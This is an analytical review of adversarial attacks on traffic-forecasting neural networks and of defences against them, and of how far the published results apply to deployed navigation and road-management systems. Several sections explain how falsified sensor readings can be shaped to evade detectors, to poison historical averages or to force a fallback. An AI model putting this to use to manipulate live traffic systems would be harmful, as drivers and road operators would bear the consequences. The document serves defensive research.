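For traffic, the result supports the suspicion that a uniform rise might explain much of the damage in 2021. Multiplying a window by 1.1 raises every reading, so the change has the same sign as the target's gradient wherever a higher reading raises the forecast. In a forecaster that mostly extends current traffic into the next hours, this agreement may account for most of p without any substitute. The agreement is harder to predict for network-wide models, because some of them respond to differences between sensors, as f = 3a − b does.

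Zhang's attacks show that a substitute trained on public data can also work without querying the target. Measuring what queries add would require two substitutes with the same architecture, one trained on the target's forecasts and the other on the traffic that actually followed. Both would have to attack the same windows with the same perturbation budget, with a uniform rise and random noise as baselines. Neither Poudel and Li nor the later studies of transfer made that comparison.

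## What the results imply for deployed traffic management

Poudel and Li assume an attack on a "deployed" model, but they ran pre-trained copies of their targets on their own computer. Five things must hold before their result applies to a working system:

1. The road agency or navigation service uses a forecasting model of the kind that researchers have attacked.
2. An outsider can collect that model's inputs and outputs.
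3. The outsider can alter the live readings.
4. The altered readings pass the operator's data checks.
5. The false forecast changes a decision, such as a driver's route or the timing of a signal.

### Which models are in use

Google Maps comes closest to the tested designs. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) described a system that groups adjacent road segments into "Supersegments" and predicts the travel time of each with a graph neural network. Like DCRNN, this network passes information along a graph of the roads, but it forecasts travel times rather than sensor readings.

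The inputs also differ. In the documentation for one of its road-data services, Google describes aggregated, anonymised Google Maps data as its most critical source. Google also uses historical patterns, users' incident reports and feeds from partners such as local transport departments. Forecasts for short routes depend largely on current data, while forecasts for the far end of a long route rely more on historical data. False current readings should therefore distort forecasts less for the later part of a long trip.

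The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi uses a model that has less in common with the 2021 targets. In *DSETA*, Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a travel-time predictor that serves hundreds of millions of requests a day. One part takes in the driver's identity, the day of the week, the origin and destination, and the weather. The other takes in details of each road link on the route, such as its length and congestion status. The model outputs a single travel time for each trip. Lyu and colleagues also update it every hour, so it would change two or three times while an attacker sending one query a second collected as many answers as Poudel and Li used.

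Public road agencies seem to use neural forecasts much less. Many control centres have decision support systems, which suggest responses to operators. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), those for freeways have relied mainly on traffic simulation. The software company Aimsun describes one in central Florida that simulates possible responses to congestion and ranks them. A pilot in Western Australia took the same approach. Its design, as described by the transport research centre iMOVE Australia, simulates the next 60 minutes of traffic and updates the forecast every five minutes.

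Virginia uses a simpler method to forecast holiday congestion. According to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Improving Holiday Congestion Forecasting on Interstate Highways*, the state's transportation department (VDOT) averages travel speeds from the past three years. This kind of model, a historical average, is the only one that the 2021 attack could not affect. The state also plans to use an AI system to predict the effects of disruptions, but VDOT's *RM3P AI-Based Decision Support System* page still lists it as "Planned".

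One of the best-documented AI systems in a control centre sets speed limits without forecasting traffic. It has controlled 67 overhead gantries along Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 8, 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that attacked general time-series models, describe the system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. They trained its controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. For each gantry, the controller uses five inputs: speed and occupancy from two nearby radar sensors, and the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. An attack on this system would falsify its data on current conditions.

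Many agencies also lack the sensors that a network-wide model needs. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) reports that researchers have tested deep models on dense detector networks, but many agencies have detectors on only 10–20% of their networks.

The substitute method does not require a neural network as its target, since Poudel and Li also used it on linear regression. An attacker might train a substitute on a simulator's outputs in the same way. None of the traffic studies tests this, and DCRNN's 54% does not show how a simulator would respond.

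### Collecting inputs and outputs

Google's travel time estimates are easy to collect. According to *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026), many researchers use them in place of real travel times even though the model is a black box. But a user chooses only the trip, as in the app. For example, the requests in *Learning Minimally-Congested Drive Times from Sparse Open Networks* (2026) specified Los Angeles, a 3:00 a.m. departure and a "best guess" traffic setting.

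An attacker could pair the travel times Google returns with public PeMS readings from the same hours and train a substitute on the pairs. The substitute would learn how Google's travel times vary with detector data that Google may not use. Its training data would include only traffic that actually occurred, which would leave its gradients poorly determined.

Zhang and colleagues published the code of the controller deployed in Nashville, with a recording of its inputs and outputs during a morning peak, so that other researchers could build on it. An outsider could therefore mount a white-box attack on that system without needing a substitute network.

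Query access also matters less than the 2021 method suggests, because the substitute networks in Zhang's 2026 study did harm without it. He concludes that operators cannot rely on keeping their models secret.

### Altering the live readings

Poudel and Li altered the readings of all 150 sensors. Zhang considers it implausible that an attacker could do this to even 20% of a city's sensors, because each one requires physical or network access.

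Systems that collect data from phones or vehicles are easier to reach, and two precedents are well known. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a traffic jam on a nearly empty street in Berlin. Analytics India Magazine's *How Can Graph Neural Networks Help Google Maps Make Better ETA Predictions* reports that the app also changed its directions. Zhang cites a congestion attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2018 on traffic signals that rely on data from connected vehicles.

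Neither attack used a substitute network. Weckert's stunt shows that someone outside Google could falsify the input to a large live service. It is weak evidence about forecasting models, because the map may have displayed the false current speeds without forecasting anything. *Adversarial diffusion attacks on graph-based traffic prediction models* notes that it is unclear which model Google Maps was using.

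There appears to be no public record of anyone using a substitute network against a working traffic system. The nearest example is a research experiment, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026). Its attacker sees only the traffic on one approach to a junction and trains a substitute for the signal controller. The attacker then uses the substitute to choose false queue reports that cause the controller to increase delays. These reports act directly on the controller, so the attack does not need a false forecast.

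Some people with access to live data would have a reason to falsify it. *Adversarial diffusion attacks on graph-based traffic prediction models* describes ride-hailing drivers who collude to report false positions and speeds, hoping to receive more orders and drive on emptier roads. Such reports could also enter the training data within about an hour at a company that, like DiDi, retrains every hour on completed trips.

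### Passing the data checks

In the 2021 experiment, Poudel and Li's one plausibility check was to keep every altered reading between −1.89 and 3.49 standard deviations from the mean, or roughly zero to 11,600 vehicles an hour. These limits ruled out negative traffic but were the same for every sensor, so a single-lane road that peaks at 1,000 vehicles an hour could show more than 400 at 3:00 in the morning. An operator who compared each sensor with its own history would probably notice such a reading.

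The Nashville system interpolates missing radar data and averages the readings over 90 seconds, which reduces noise. A false value that lasted only 30 seconds would make up about a third of the average, while one that lasted the full 90 seconds would make up all of it.

The system also has safety rules for the speed limits it posts. For example, the limit may fall by no more than 10 miles an hour from one gantry to the next, and it must stay close to the speed of traffic. The system takes the traffic speed from radar data, so the second rule can catch a bad decision based on accurate data but may not catch one based on a false reading.

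Published advice to agencies mostly concerns faulty equipment. The US Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026), which draws on the Nashville project, recommends confirming that devices produce reliable data before building a model on them. Work on deliberate falsification is at an earlier stage. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026), a trade-press report, describes a model that researchers at Georgia Tech and the state's transportation department are building to show that they can detect suspicious irregularities in highway network data. Other agencies may have better checks that they do not publish.

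### Attacking a single corridor

Zhang argues that earlier studies assumed attackers had too much power and measured the wrong kind of harm. His threat model (what the attacker knows, can do and wants) differs from the 2021 assumptions on five points.

| | Poudel and Li | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | None, but any number of queries | None; a substitute trained on public data, or a limited number of queries |
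| Sensors altered | All 150 | A few, such as those along one route |
| Sensors observed | All 150 | Some, with the rest estimated from the road graph |
| Goal | Raise the error across the network | Falsify the forecast on chosen links |
| Limit on false readings | 0.2 standard deviations | Any value the sensor could report, if it fits its surroundings |

An attacker who wants traffic to leave a particular road gains nothing from forecast errors on the other side of the city. Zhang gives making a rival corridor look slow, clearing a route and sending drivers past a chosen place as examples of realistic goals. He also rejects the fixed limit on how much an attacker can change the data. Researchers took that limit from attacks on images, where a change has to be too small for a person to see. Someone who controls a traffic sensor can make it report any value within its range, and is constrained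 instead by how easy it is to reject a lone, impossible reading.

The average error over a whole network can hide this kind of attack. Zhang tested Graph WaveNet on data from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and his main attack raised the error on a corridor of five sensors from 1.9 to 41.1 miles an hour. Averaged over all 325 sensors, that adds only about 0.6 miles an hour. This is still a rise of about 30% if the whole network's usual error is also near 1.9, so Zhang's statement that the network-wide error "barely" moves is true mainly in absolute terms. The attack would be much harder to see in a larger network, or in a daily average if it lasted only an hour. The average also would not show which road was affected.

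The attack imitates real congestion. It searches for false readings that bring the corridor's forecast close to an invented traffic jam, with penalties for three things: the total size of the changes, disagreement with neighbouring sensors, and sudden jumps over time. The penalty for jumps adds up

|x_t − 2x_{t−1} + x_{t−2}|

over successive readings x. A steady decline from 68 to 66 to 64 miles an hour costs nothing, whereas a dip from 68 to 58 and back to 68 costs 20. The false readings therefore resemble a slowdown that builds up gradually along a stretch of road. Deployed models already struggle with irregular congestion, which accounted for about 60% of DiDi's major prediction failures in 2024, according to Lyu and colleagues.

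The attack's largest results are less realistic than its design. On the Los Angeles speed data, the attack raised STAGGCN's corridor error to 105 miles an hour. No forecast within the normal range of traffic speeds could be that wrong, so the model must have predicted impossible speeds, which a simple check on its output would catch.

Zhang's case study on the Bay Area data is more plausible. The true speed on a five-sensor freeway corridor was 68.1 miles an hour, and the attack lowered the readings there from 68.7 to 58.6. Graph WaveNet's forecast fell to 31 without any defence, and still fell to 53.9 after adversarial training, in which Zhang trained the model on this same attack.

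| Forecast speed | Time to drive five miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 68.1 mph (true speed) | 4.4 minutes | |
| 53.9 mph (adversarially trained model) | 5.6 minutes | 26% |
| 31 mph (no defence) | 9.7 minutes | 120% |

Zhang reports the 26%, which applies to the defended model. The 120% follows from his figure for the undefended one.

Both figures probably overstate what an outsider could do, because they seem to come from white-box attacks, which are stronger than Zhang's transferred ones. Zhang's attacks are white-box unless he notes otherwise, and he notes no exception for the case study.

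Zhang also does not compare his attack with one that falsely reports a jam at the same sensors without using gradients. With gradients, a 10-mile-an-hour change in the readings produced a 37-mile-an-hour change in the forecast, which would help an attacker avoid notice. If the operator has no checks, a crude false report might work as well.

### Changing a decision

Zhang considers a 26% longer travel time enough to trigger rerouting, but he did not test this with a routing service. On his five-mile corridor, the increase is about 70 seconds. A service that picked the fastest route would divert drivers if the best alternative took five minutes, but not if it took six. Given the undefended forecast of 9.7 minutes, it would divert them in both cases.

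When a navigation service does divert drivers, it can also affect people who don't use it. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), a Google Research article, shows that how navigation apps choose routes affects the efficiency of the road network.

Signal control responds less predictably to forecasts. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine junctions in Xuancheng, China, using demand reconstructed from real traffic records. The forecasts had about 4% less error than historical averages, but a controller using them produced queues 6.09% longer, in vehicle-seconds, than one that ignored future arrivals. Giving the controller the exact arrivals for the next minute still made queues 3.39% longer. With only seven test days, neither difference was statistically significant.

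One reason is that only two of the nine Xuancheng junctions gave the controller a choice. The other seven had a single effective signal phase, so no forecast could have changed the signal. Long and colleagues also built an artificial junction where two streams of traffic competed and a burst of vehicles was about to arrive in one of them. Knowing the future there cut the controller's internal cost by 61.5%. They note that a small error near a critical queue length can reverse the controller's decision. An attacker could therefore do nothing at seven of the Xuancheng junctions, but might do real harm at a junction close to such a threshold. Long and colleagues did not test deliberately false forecasts.

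The damage can also be judged against traffic managers' accuracy standards. Hamad and colleagues use a limit of 10% error, taken from a guide in which it is the usual upper bound for speed and flow in traffic management and planning. FGSM raised GCGRNN's RMSE from 13% to 16% of the average flow in the 2021 data, which was about 4,080 vehicles an hour, and DCRNN's from 19% to 29%. By this rough measure, both models exceeded the limit even before the attack. GCGRNN's MAE before the attack was within the limit, at about 8%, but Poudel and Li report no MAE under attack.

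People can also review the response to a forecast before it takes effect. For some responses, Tennessee's system only makes recommendations, and the Tennessee Department of Transportation planned to measure how often technicians changed or ignored them. Speed limits leave less room for human review because they can change every 30 seconds. Gantries with the normal 70-mile-an-hour maximum display the learned controller's choice without correction by the safety rules about 98% of the time.

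### Is the danger overstated or understated?

Poudel and Li acknowledge limits of their experiment. The attacker's data were complete and accurate, whereas real data may have gaps. The experiment covered flow but not speed or travel time, the quantities that navigation services forecast. They did not study how a false forecast would affect the way autonomous vehicles navigate or coordinate, and they suggest doing so in simulation because tests on real roads could be dangerous.

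They also note that GCGRNN and DCRNN do not account for weekdays, seasons or holidays. Some deployed models use this kind of information. An attacker who falsified traffic readings could not change the weekday or weather inputs to DiDi's model, but those inputs would not necessarily protect the forecast.

These limits support the view that studies like this one overstate the danger. The attacker in the 2021 study could query the target freely, alter every sensor and choose new false readings for each window. No known attacker of a real traffic system has had all these powers. The control centres with public documentation mostly use simulation, historical averages or current readings, so the reported 54% does not apply to them.

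But the same experiment could understate the harm to a particular road. Poudel and Li averaged the error over 150 sensors and did not target any one of them. Zhang's attacker works with far fewer sensors and causes much larger errors where they affect a driver or a signal controller.

Zhang holds both views, which are compatible because one concerns how likely an attack is and the other how much effect it could have if it succeeded. Navigation services have the most reason for concern, since Google uses a graph-based model and outsiders have already falsified its live data. But the evidence is stronger for tampering with the data than for using a substitute network, because Weckert falsified the data using only phones.

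## Defences and what each one stops

An operator can defend a forecasting model during training, when outsiders query it, when live readings arrive, and when someone acts on a forecast. Researchers have concentrated on training and on checking the readings.

### Limiting what outsiders learn from queries

An operator can cap queries, log them or return less precise answers. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the SPSA attack's 60,000 queries for one input window would take 60 days, and the window would be out of date long before then. Under the same cap, an attacker could make the 9,157 queries used to build Poudel and Li's substitute in about nine days, then reuse the substitute on every new window.

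Logging can also miss some attacks. An attacker who estimates gradients sends thousands of nearly identical windows, which an operator could easily spot. But Poudel and Li trained their substitutes on ordinary traffic windows from a public archive, and queries using those windows would look like a customer's normal requests.

Rounding the forecasts does little harm to a substitute trained on them. Rounding to the nearest 100 vehicles an hour would add a typical error of 100/√12, or about 29 vehicles, which is small next to GCGRNN's own RMSE of 530. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 would add a typical error of 289 and raise the RMSE for honest customers to about 604, almost as high as the 607 that the BIM attack caused. Even then, the substitute would average out much of the rounding error.

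None of these measures affects an attacker who, like the one in Zhang's tests, trains a substitute on public data and never queries the target. Query limits therefore mainly stop attacks that find a new perturbation by trial and error on the target.

Zhu and colleagues, who ran the SPSA attack in *Adversarial diffusion attacks on graph-based traffic prediction models*, also advise operators to keep the road graph secret and update the model often. Their results give mixed support for secrecy. In Los Angeles, choosing sensors by querying the model moved the forecasts of all three models further than any method that chose them from the graph. In Hong Kong, the best graph-based method did slightly better on two of the three models. The comparison is also confounded, because the experiment based the cost of attacking each sensor on its number of connections, and the query-based attack took those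 costs into account.

Frequently updating the forecasting model would disrupt an attack that needs 30,000 iterations on one version of it. Updates would probably be less effective against an attack that uses a substitute network, since perturbations that transfer between architectures should also transfer between versions of the same architecture.

### Dropping parts of the data during training

The change to training that adds the least work is drop regularisation, which leaves out random parts of the data so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. Zhu and colleagues tested three versions, each with a drop rate of 30%. Dropout removes rows of readings, DropNode removes sensors from the graph, and DropEdge removes links between sensors. The table shows how far, on average, the SPSA attack moved the forecasts of three graph-based models, in kilometres an hour.

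| City and model | No dropping | Dropout | DropNode | DropEdge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, ST-GCN | 5.46 | 5.65 | 6.86 | 11.60 |
| Los Angeles, T-GCN | 4.36 | 3.43 | 3.49 | 2.79 |
| Los Angeles, A3T-GCN | 12.74 | 3.07 | 18.59 | 6.18 |
| Hong Kong, ST-GCN | 23.34 | 11.89 | 14.53 | 25.84 |
| Hong Kong, T-GCN | 12.21 | 12.34 | 11.63 | 11.43 |
| Hong Kong, A3T-GCN | 32.86 | 41.77 | 11.44 | 91.77 |

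Zhu and colleagues recommend Dropout, but it helped in only three of the six cases against this attack, compared with all six against a weaker attack that picked sensors from the graph. DropEdge nearly tripled the damage to A3T-GCN in Hong Kong, where the average speed is 45 kilometres an hour.

The two largest improvements also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Dropout cut the damage to A3T-GCN in Los Angeles by three quarters, but accuracy without an attack fell from 89% to 73%. DropNode cut the damage to the same model in Hong Kong by about two thirds, but accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Both models may have become less vulnerable to attack partly because they had learned to rely less on the readings.

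### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the operator attacks the model during training and teaches it to forecast correctly anyway. The training solves a min-max problem:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here f_θ is the forecaster with parameters θ, x is an input window, y is the traffic that followed, δ is the perturbation and L measures the error. The inner maximisation looks for the most harmful perturbation within the budget ε, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked window.

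The trade-off is easiest to see in a linear model. Ribeiro and Schön showed that such a model's worst error under attack is its ordinary error plus the budget times W, the sum of its absolute weights. With a budget of 100 vehicles, a model with an error of 300 and W = 1.5 could be wrong by up to 450, while a model with an error of 340 and W = 0.9 could be wrong by at most 430. Ordinary training would select the first model and adversarial training the second, which is less accurate when there is no attack.

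Liu and colleagues tested the method on Graph WaveNet with speed data from the San Francisco Bay Area. They trained the model on their own attack, which uses gradients to choose which sensors to falsify. When they then attacked randomly chosen sensors, the trained model's MAE was 2.47 miles an hour, compared with 6.15 for the undefended model. The MAE on real readings rose from 2.03 to 2.09. They also tried L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, but it did not stop the attack.

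On these figures, the defended model has a lower average error than the undefended one once an attacker falsifies more than about 1.7% of windows, or 25 minutes a day. However, the defence results cover only attacks that choose sensors in four simpler ways. They leave out Liu and colleagues' strongest attack, which raised the undefended model's error to 6.47.

### RDAT

*Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) extends this work with a method called reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT). It reports that attacking more sensors during training did not make a model more robust. With 80% of sensors attacked, training became unstable and the model overfitted, while attacking 10% worked better. Changing the attacked sensors throughout training also worked better than always attacking the best-connected ones.

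RDAT uses a second network to choose which 10% of sensors to attack. This network is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for choices that harm the forecaster more than those of a standard selection method. The forecaster's error alone would be a misleading reward, because it falls as the forecaster becomes more robust, making good choices look bad.

The other addition deals with forgetting. When the attacked sensors keep changing, the model can lose its resistance to earlier attacks. RDAT therefore compares the current model's forecast for an attacked window with what the previous epoch's model forecast for the real one. The training loss is

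MSE(f(x′), y) + α · MSE(f(x′), f_prev(x))

where x′ is the attacked window, f_prev is the model from the previous pass through the data, and α is 0.4.

The table gives the MAE first on real readings, then under a white-box attack on a random 20% of sensors. Values for PeMS-D4 are in vehicles per five minutes. ASTGCN is a graph-based forecasting model that uses attention.

| Model and data | No defence | Standard adversarial training | RDAT |
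|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area (mph) | 1.78 → 6.42 | 1.89 → 2.19 | 1.80 → 2.02 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 22.4 → 84.8 | 23.7 → 26.2 | 24.4 → 25.7 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.9 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 39.8 | 34.3 → 41.5 |
| ASTGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.3 → 111.9 | 34.7 → 60.9 | 35.0 → 57.2 |

Standard adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. RDAT's further gain for Graph WaveNet on PeMS-D4 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and on STGCN RDAT did slightly worse than the standard method against this attack. RDAT also raised the error on real readings by an amount that depended heavily on the model. The increase was 1% for Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area, but 23% for STGCN and 28% for ASTGCN on PeMS-D4.

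Liu, Zhang and Liu tested RDAT only against attacks that changed each reading by at most a fixed amount, the same kind used in training. Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over to others. Lin, Lai and colleagues added adversarial training to their own traffic forecaster and found slightly better resistance to Gaussian noise but no significant evidence of better resistance to missing data.

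### Attacks that look like congestion

Zhang tested RDAT against his congestion-shaped attack, which has no fixed budget but must fit the surrounding traffic. He also tested adversarial training on that attack and his own defence, VetTraffic. The table gives the MAE on the attacked five-sensor corridor for seven of his 15 combinations of model and data.

| Model and data | No defence | RDAT | Trained on the same attack | VetTraffic |
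|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, Los Angeles | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN, Los Angeles | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

RDAT was worse than no defence in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For STAGGCN on PeMS-D4, the error was 145.0 with RDAT and 137.2 without it. Zhang calls RDAT "nearly useless" against this attack, which is fair for Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area, where it reduced the error by 3%, but not for every model. It reduced DCRNN's error by 14% to 27% on the three datasets and STTN's by about half in the Bay Area. For STTN on PeMS-D4, it beat both VetTraffic and adversarial training on the attack itself.

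Zhang argues that the results are poor because false readings shaped like a traffic jam could also occur on a real road. A model that learns to ignore them will also tend to ignore real jams.

Training on the congestion-shaped attack helped much more, but mainly against the exact version used in training, which falsifies sensor readings on the target corridor and its immediate neighbours on the road graph. When Zhang let the attacker falsify readings up to three links away, the adversarially trained STGCN's error in the Bay Area rose from 13.7 to 34.8 miles an hour.

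### Detecting false readings

An operator can also try to detect false readings before they affect the forecast, most simply by comparing live data with records of normal operation. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) points out that careful attackers evade such checks by keeping their data within the range of normal variation.

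Any detector also needs an alarm threshold. Anand and Pappas note that a low threshold produces many false alarms, while a high one lets larger attacks through. They choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false alarm rate, then train the forecaster on attacks that stay just below it. This reduced MAE under attack by up to 10%, a smaller improvement than in the traffic results above, though the model and type of attack were different.

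VetTraffic combines a detector with an adversarially trained forecaster. It works as follows:

1. For each sensor, it subtracts the weighted average of the sensors downstream from the reading, and does the same for the sensors upstream. If a sensor reports 58 miles an hour while its downstream neighbours average 67, the difference is −9. It also measures how abruptly the reading changes over time.
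2. A small graph network turns these differences into a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for each sensor.
3. Another small network, the adapter, combines the score with the reading, the neighbours' average and the differences, and adds a correction to the forecaster's input.
4. The forecaster, which Zhang has already trained on the congestion-shaped attack, makes its forecast from the corrected input. Its parameters stay frozen.

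Zhang trains only the detector and the adapter. At each training step, Zhang attacks the whole system, labels the falsified sensors and penalises both forecasting errors and wrong suspicion scores. The adapter's output starts at zero, so VetTraffic begins with the same forecasts as the frozen model. Zhang then keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on validation data.

Zhang rejects the simpler design of replacing each suspicious reading with its neighbours' average, because this discards the original reading and fails when the attacker has falsified the neighbours' readings too.

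VetTraffic had a lower error than adversarial training on the same attack in 13 of the 15 combinations. The median reduction was about 12%. The two exceptions were both in Los Angeles, where VetTraffic tied for STGCN and had a slightly higher error for STTN. Zhang gives the largest gain as 6.7 in his text, but his table shows a gain of 9.3 miles an hour for STAGGCN in Los Angeles.

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training rather than from the detection added to it. For Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area, adversarial training cut the error from 41.1 to 14.3, and detection cut it further to 11.9, which is still about six times the error without an attack. In Los Angeles, the two defences together left Graph WaveNet with an error of 26.6, only 13% lower than with no defence.

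Detection is most useful against attacks that differ from those in training. When the attacker falsified sensors up to two links away, detection's largest gain over adversarial training was 10.6 vehicles per five minutes, for STGCN on PeMS-D4. In Zhang's Bay Area case study, VetTraffic forecast 60.3 miles an hour, which would have made the trip look about 13% longer than it was, compared with 26% for the adversarially trained model alone.

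### An attacker who knows about the detector

Researchers have broken many detection defences by designing attacks that take the detector into account. Zhang therefore gave his attacker full access to VetTraffic and, in a further test, made the attack also minimise the suspicion score. Graph WaveNet's error in the Bay Area rose from 11.9 to 13.6 miles an hour, still below the 14.2 with adversarial training alone. The informed attacker thus removed about three quarters of the benefit of adding detection, which fell from 2.3 miles an hour to 0.6.

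Zhang also varied the number of attack steps from 10 to 80, and the error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8. He takes this as evidence that the defence does not merely hide its gradients, because an attack without useful gradients would stop improving. But it also means that his standard 40-step attack understates the error an attacker could cause by using more steps.

An attacker who controls a whole region could also avoid the detector by scaling every reading by the same factor. Multiplying them all by 1.1 raises the differences between neighbours by only 10%, so they would look almost normal. VetTraffic's error for Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area rose from 11.7 to 15.3 miles an hour as the falsified area grew from one link beyond the corridor to three. But falsifying an entire network requires far more access than most attackers are likely to have.

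### Telling attacks from real jams

A detector that flagged real congestion would make forecasts worse just when drivers need them. Zhang tested VetTraffic on the slowest quarter of the real inputs, and it flagged none of them, compared with 62% to 100% of inputs under attack. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real slowdown, was 0.996 to 1.0.

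The slowest quarter of the data probably consists mostly of ordinary rush hours, which build up gradually along a road. A crash can stop traffic at one sensor while the next one downstream still reads 65 miles an hour, a pattern that looks more like a false reading. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could wrongly flag a genuine event with the same pattern.

A false-flag rate of 0.1%, which would round to 0%, would still produce about 94 false flags a day on the 325 Bay Area sensors, which together take 93,600 readings a day at five-minute steps. VetTraffic can tolerate some false flags because a flag only changes how the forecaster uses a reading, but an operator could not tolerate them if each one meant sending a technician to the sensor.

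Zhang lists other limits. The detector helps little where real traffic is noisy, as in the Los Angeles data. An attacker can sometimes exploit the adapter itself, as happened with STTN. Training also needs labels showing which sensors were falsified. VetTraffic does not address attacks on the road graph.

Operators can rely less on the detector if they protect the sensors that matter most. Zhu and colleagues suggest identifying these before deployment, patrolling them and blocking their data when it looks wrong. A road map may be enough to find them. In Zhang's tests, attacking the best-connected sensors did the most damage in three of four cases, and an operator can identify those sensors in the same way as an attacker.

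### Falling back on the historical average

An operator that suspects an attack can switch to the historical average, which does not use live readings. The switch helps only if the attack has made the neural forecast less accurate than the historical average. In the 2021 experiment, switching would have improved on DCRNN's forecasts under both FGSM and BIM, but not on GCGRNN's, which stayed more accurate than the historical average under attack.

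A real operator would not know for certain that an attack was under way. For DCRNN, switching lowers the average RMSE only if at least 35% of the alarms are real attacks when the attacker uses FGSM, or at least 65% when the attacker uses BIM. These thresholds are hard to meet when attacks are rare. If an attacker falsified one window in 1,000, and a detector caught every attack but also raised a false alarm on 1% of normal windows, only about 9% of its alarms would be real attacks.

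The case for switching to the historical average is much stronger when an attack targets a single corridor. Graph WaveNet's error on the Los Angeles corridor was 4.0 miles an hour without an attack and 26.6 under attack, even with VetTraffic. The historical average had an MAE of 4.16 on Los Angeles speeds in the original DCRNN study. The figures cover different sets of sensors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching would reduce the average error even if only one alarm in a hundred were real. The operator could also switch only the flagged corridor and keep the neural forecast everywhere else.

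An attacker could trigger the fallback by sending obviously false readings, leaving the operator without a useful forecast during a crash. A long-running attack could also corrupt the historical data the fallback uses. If an attacker lowered a corridor's reported speed by 10 miles an hour at 8:00 every Monday, a four-week average would fall by 2.5 miles an hour after one week and by the full 10 after four. The fallback would already contain the false jam by the time the operator noticed the attack and switched to it.

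Operators can make this harder by keeping flagged readings out of the history, or by using the median of past weeks instead of the mean. The median of five Mondays stays within the range of the genuine readings even if two of the five are false. But it takes longer to reflect a lasting change, such as a new lane, because at least three of the five Mondays have to come after the change.
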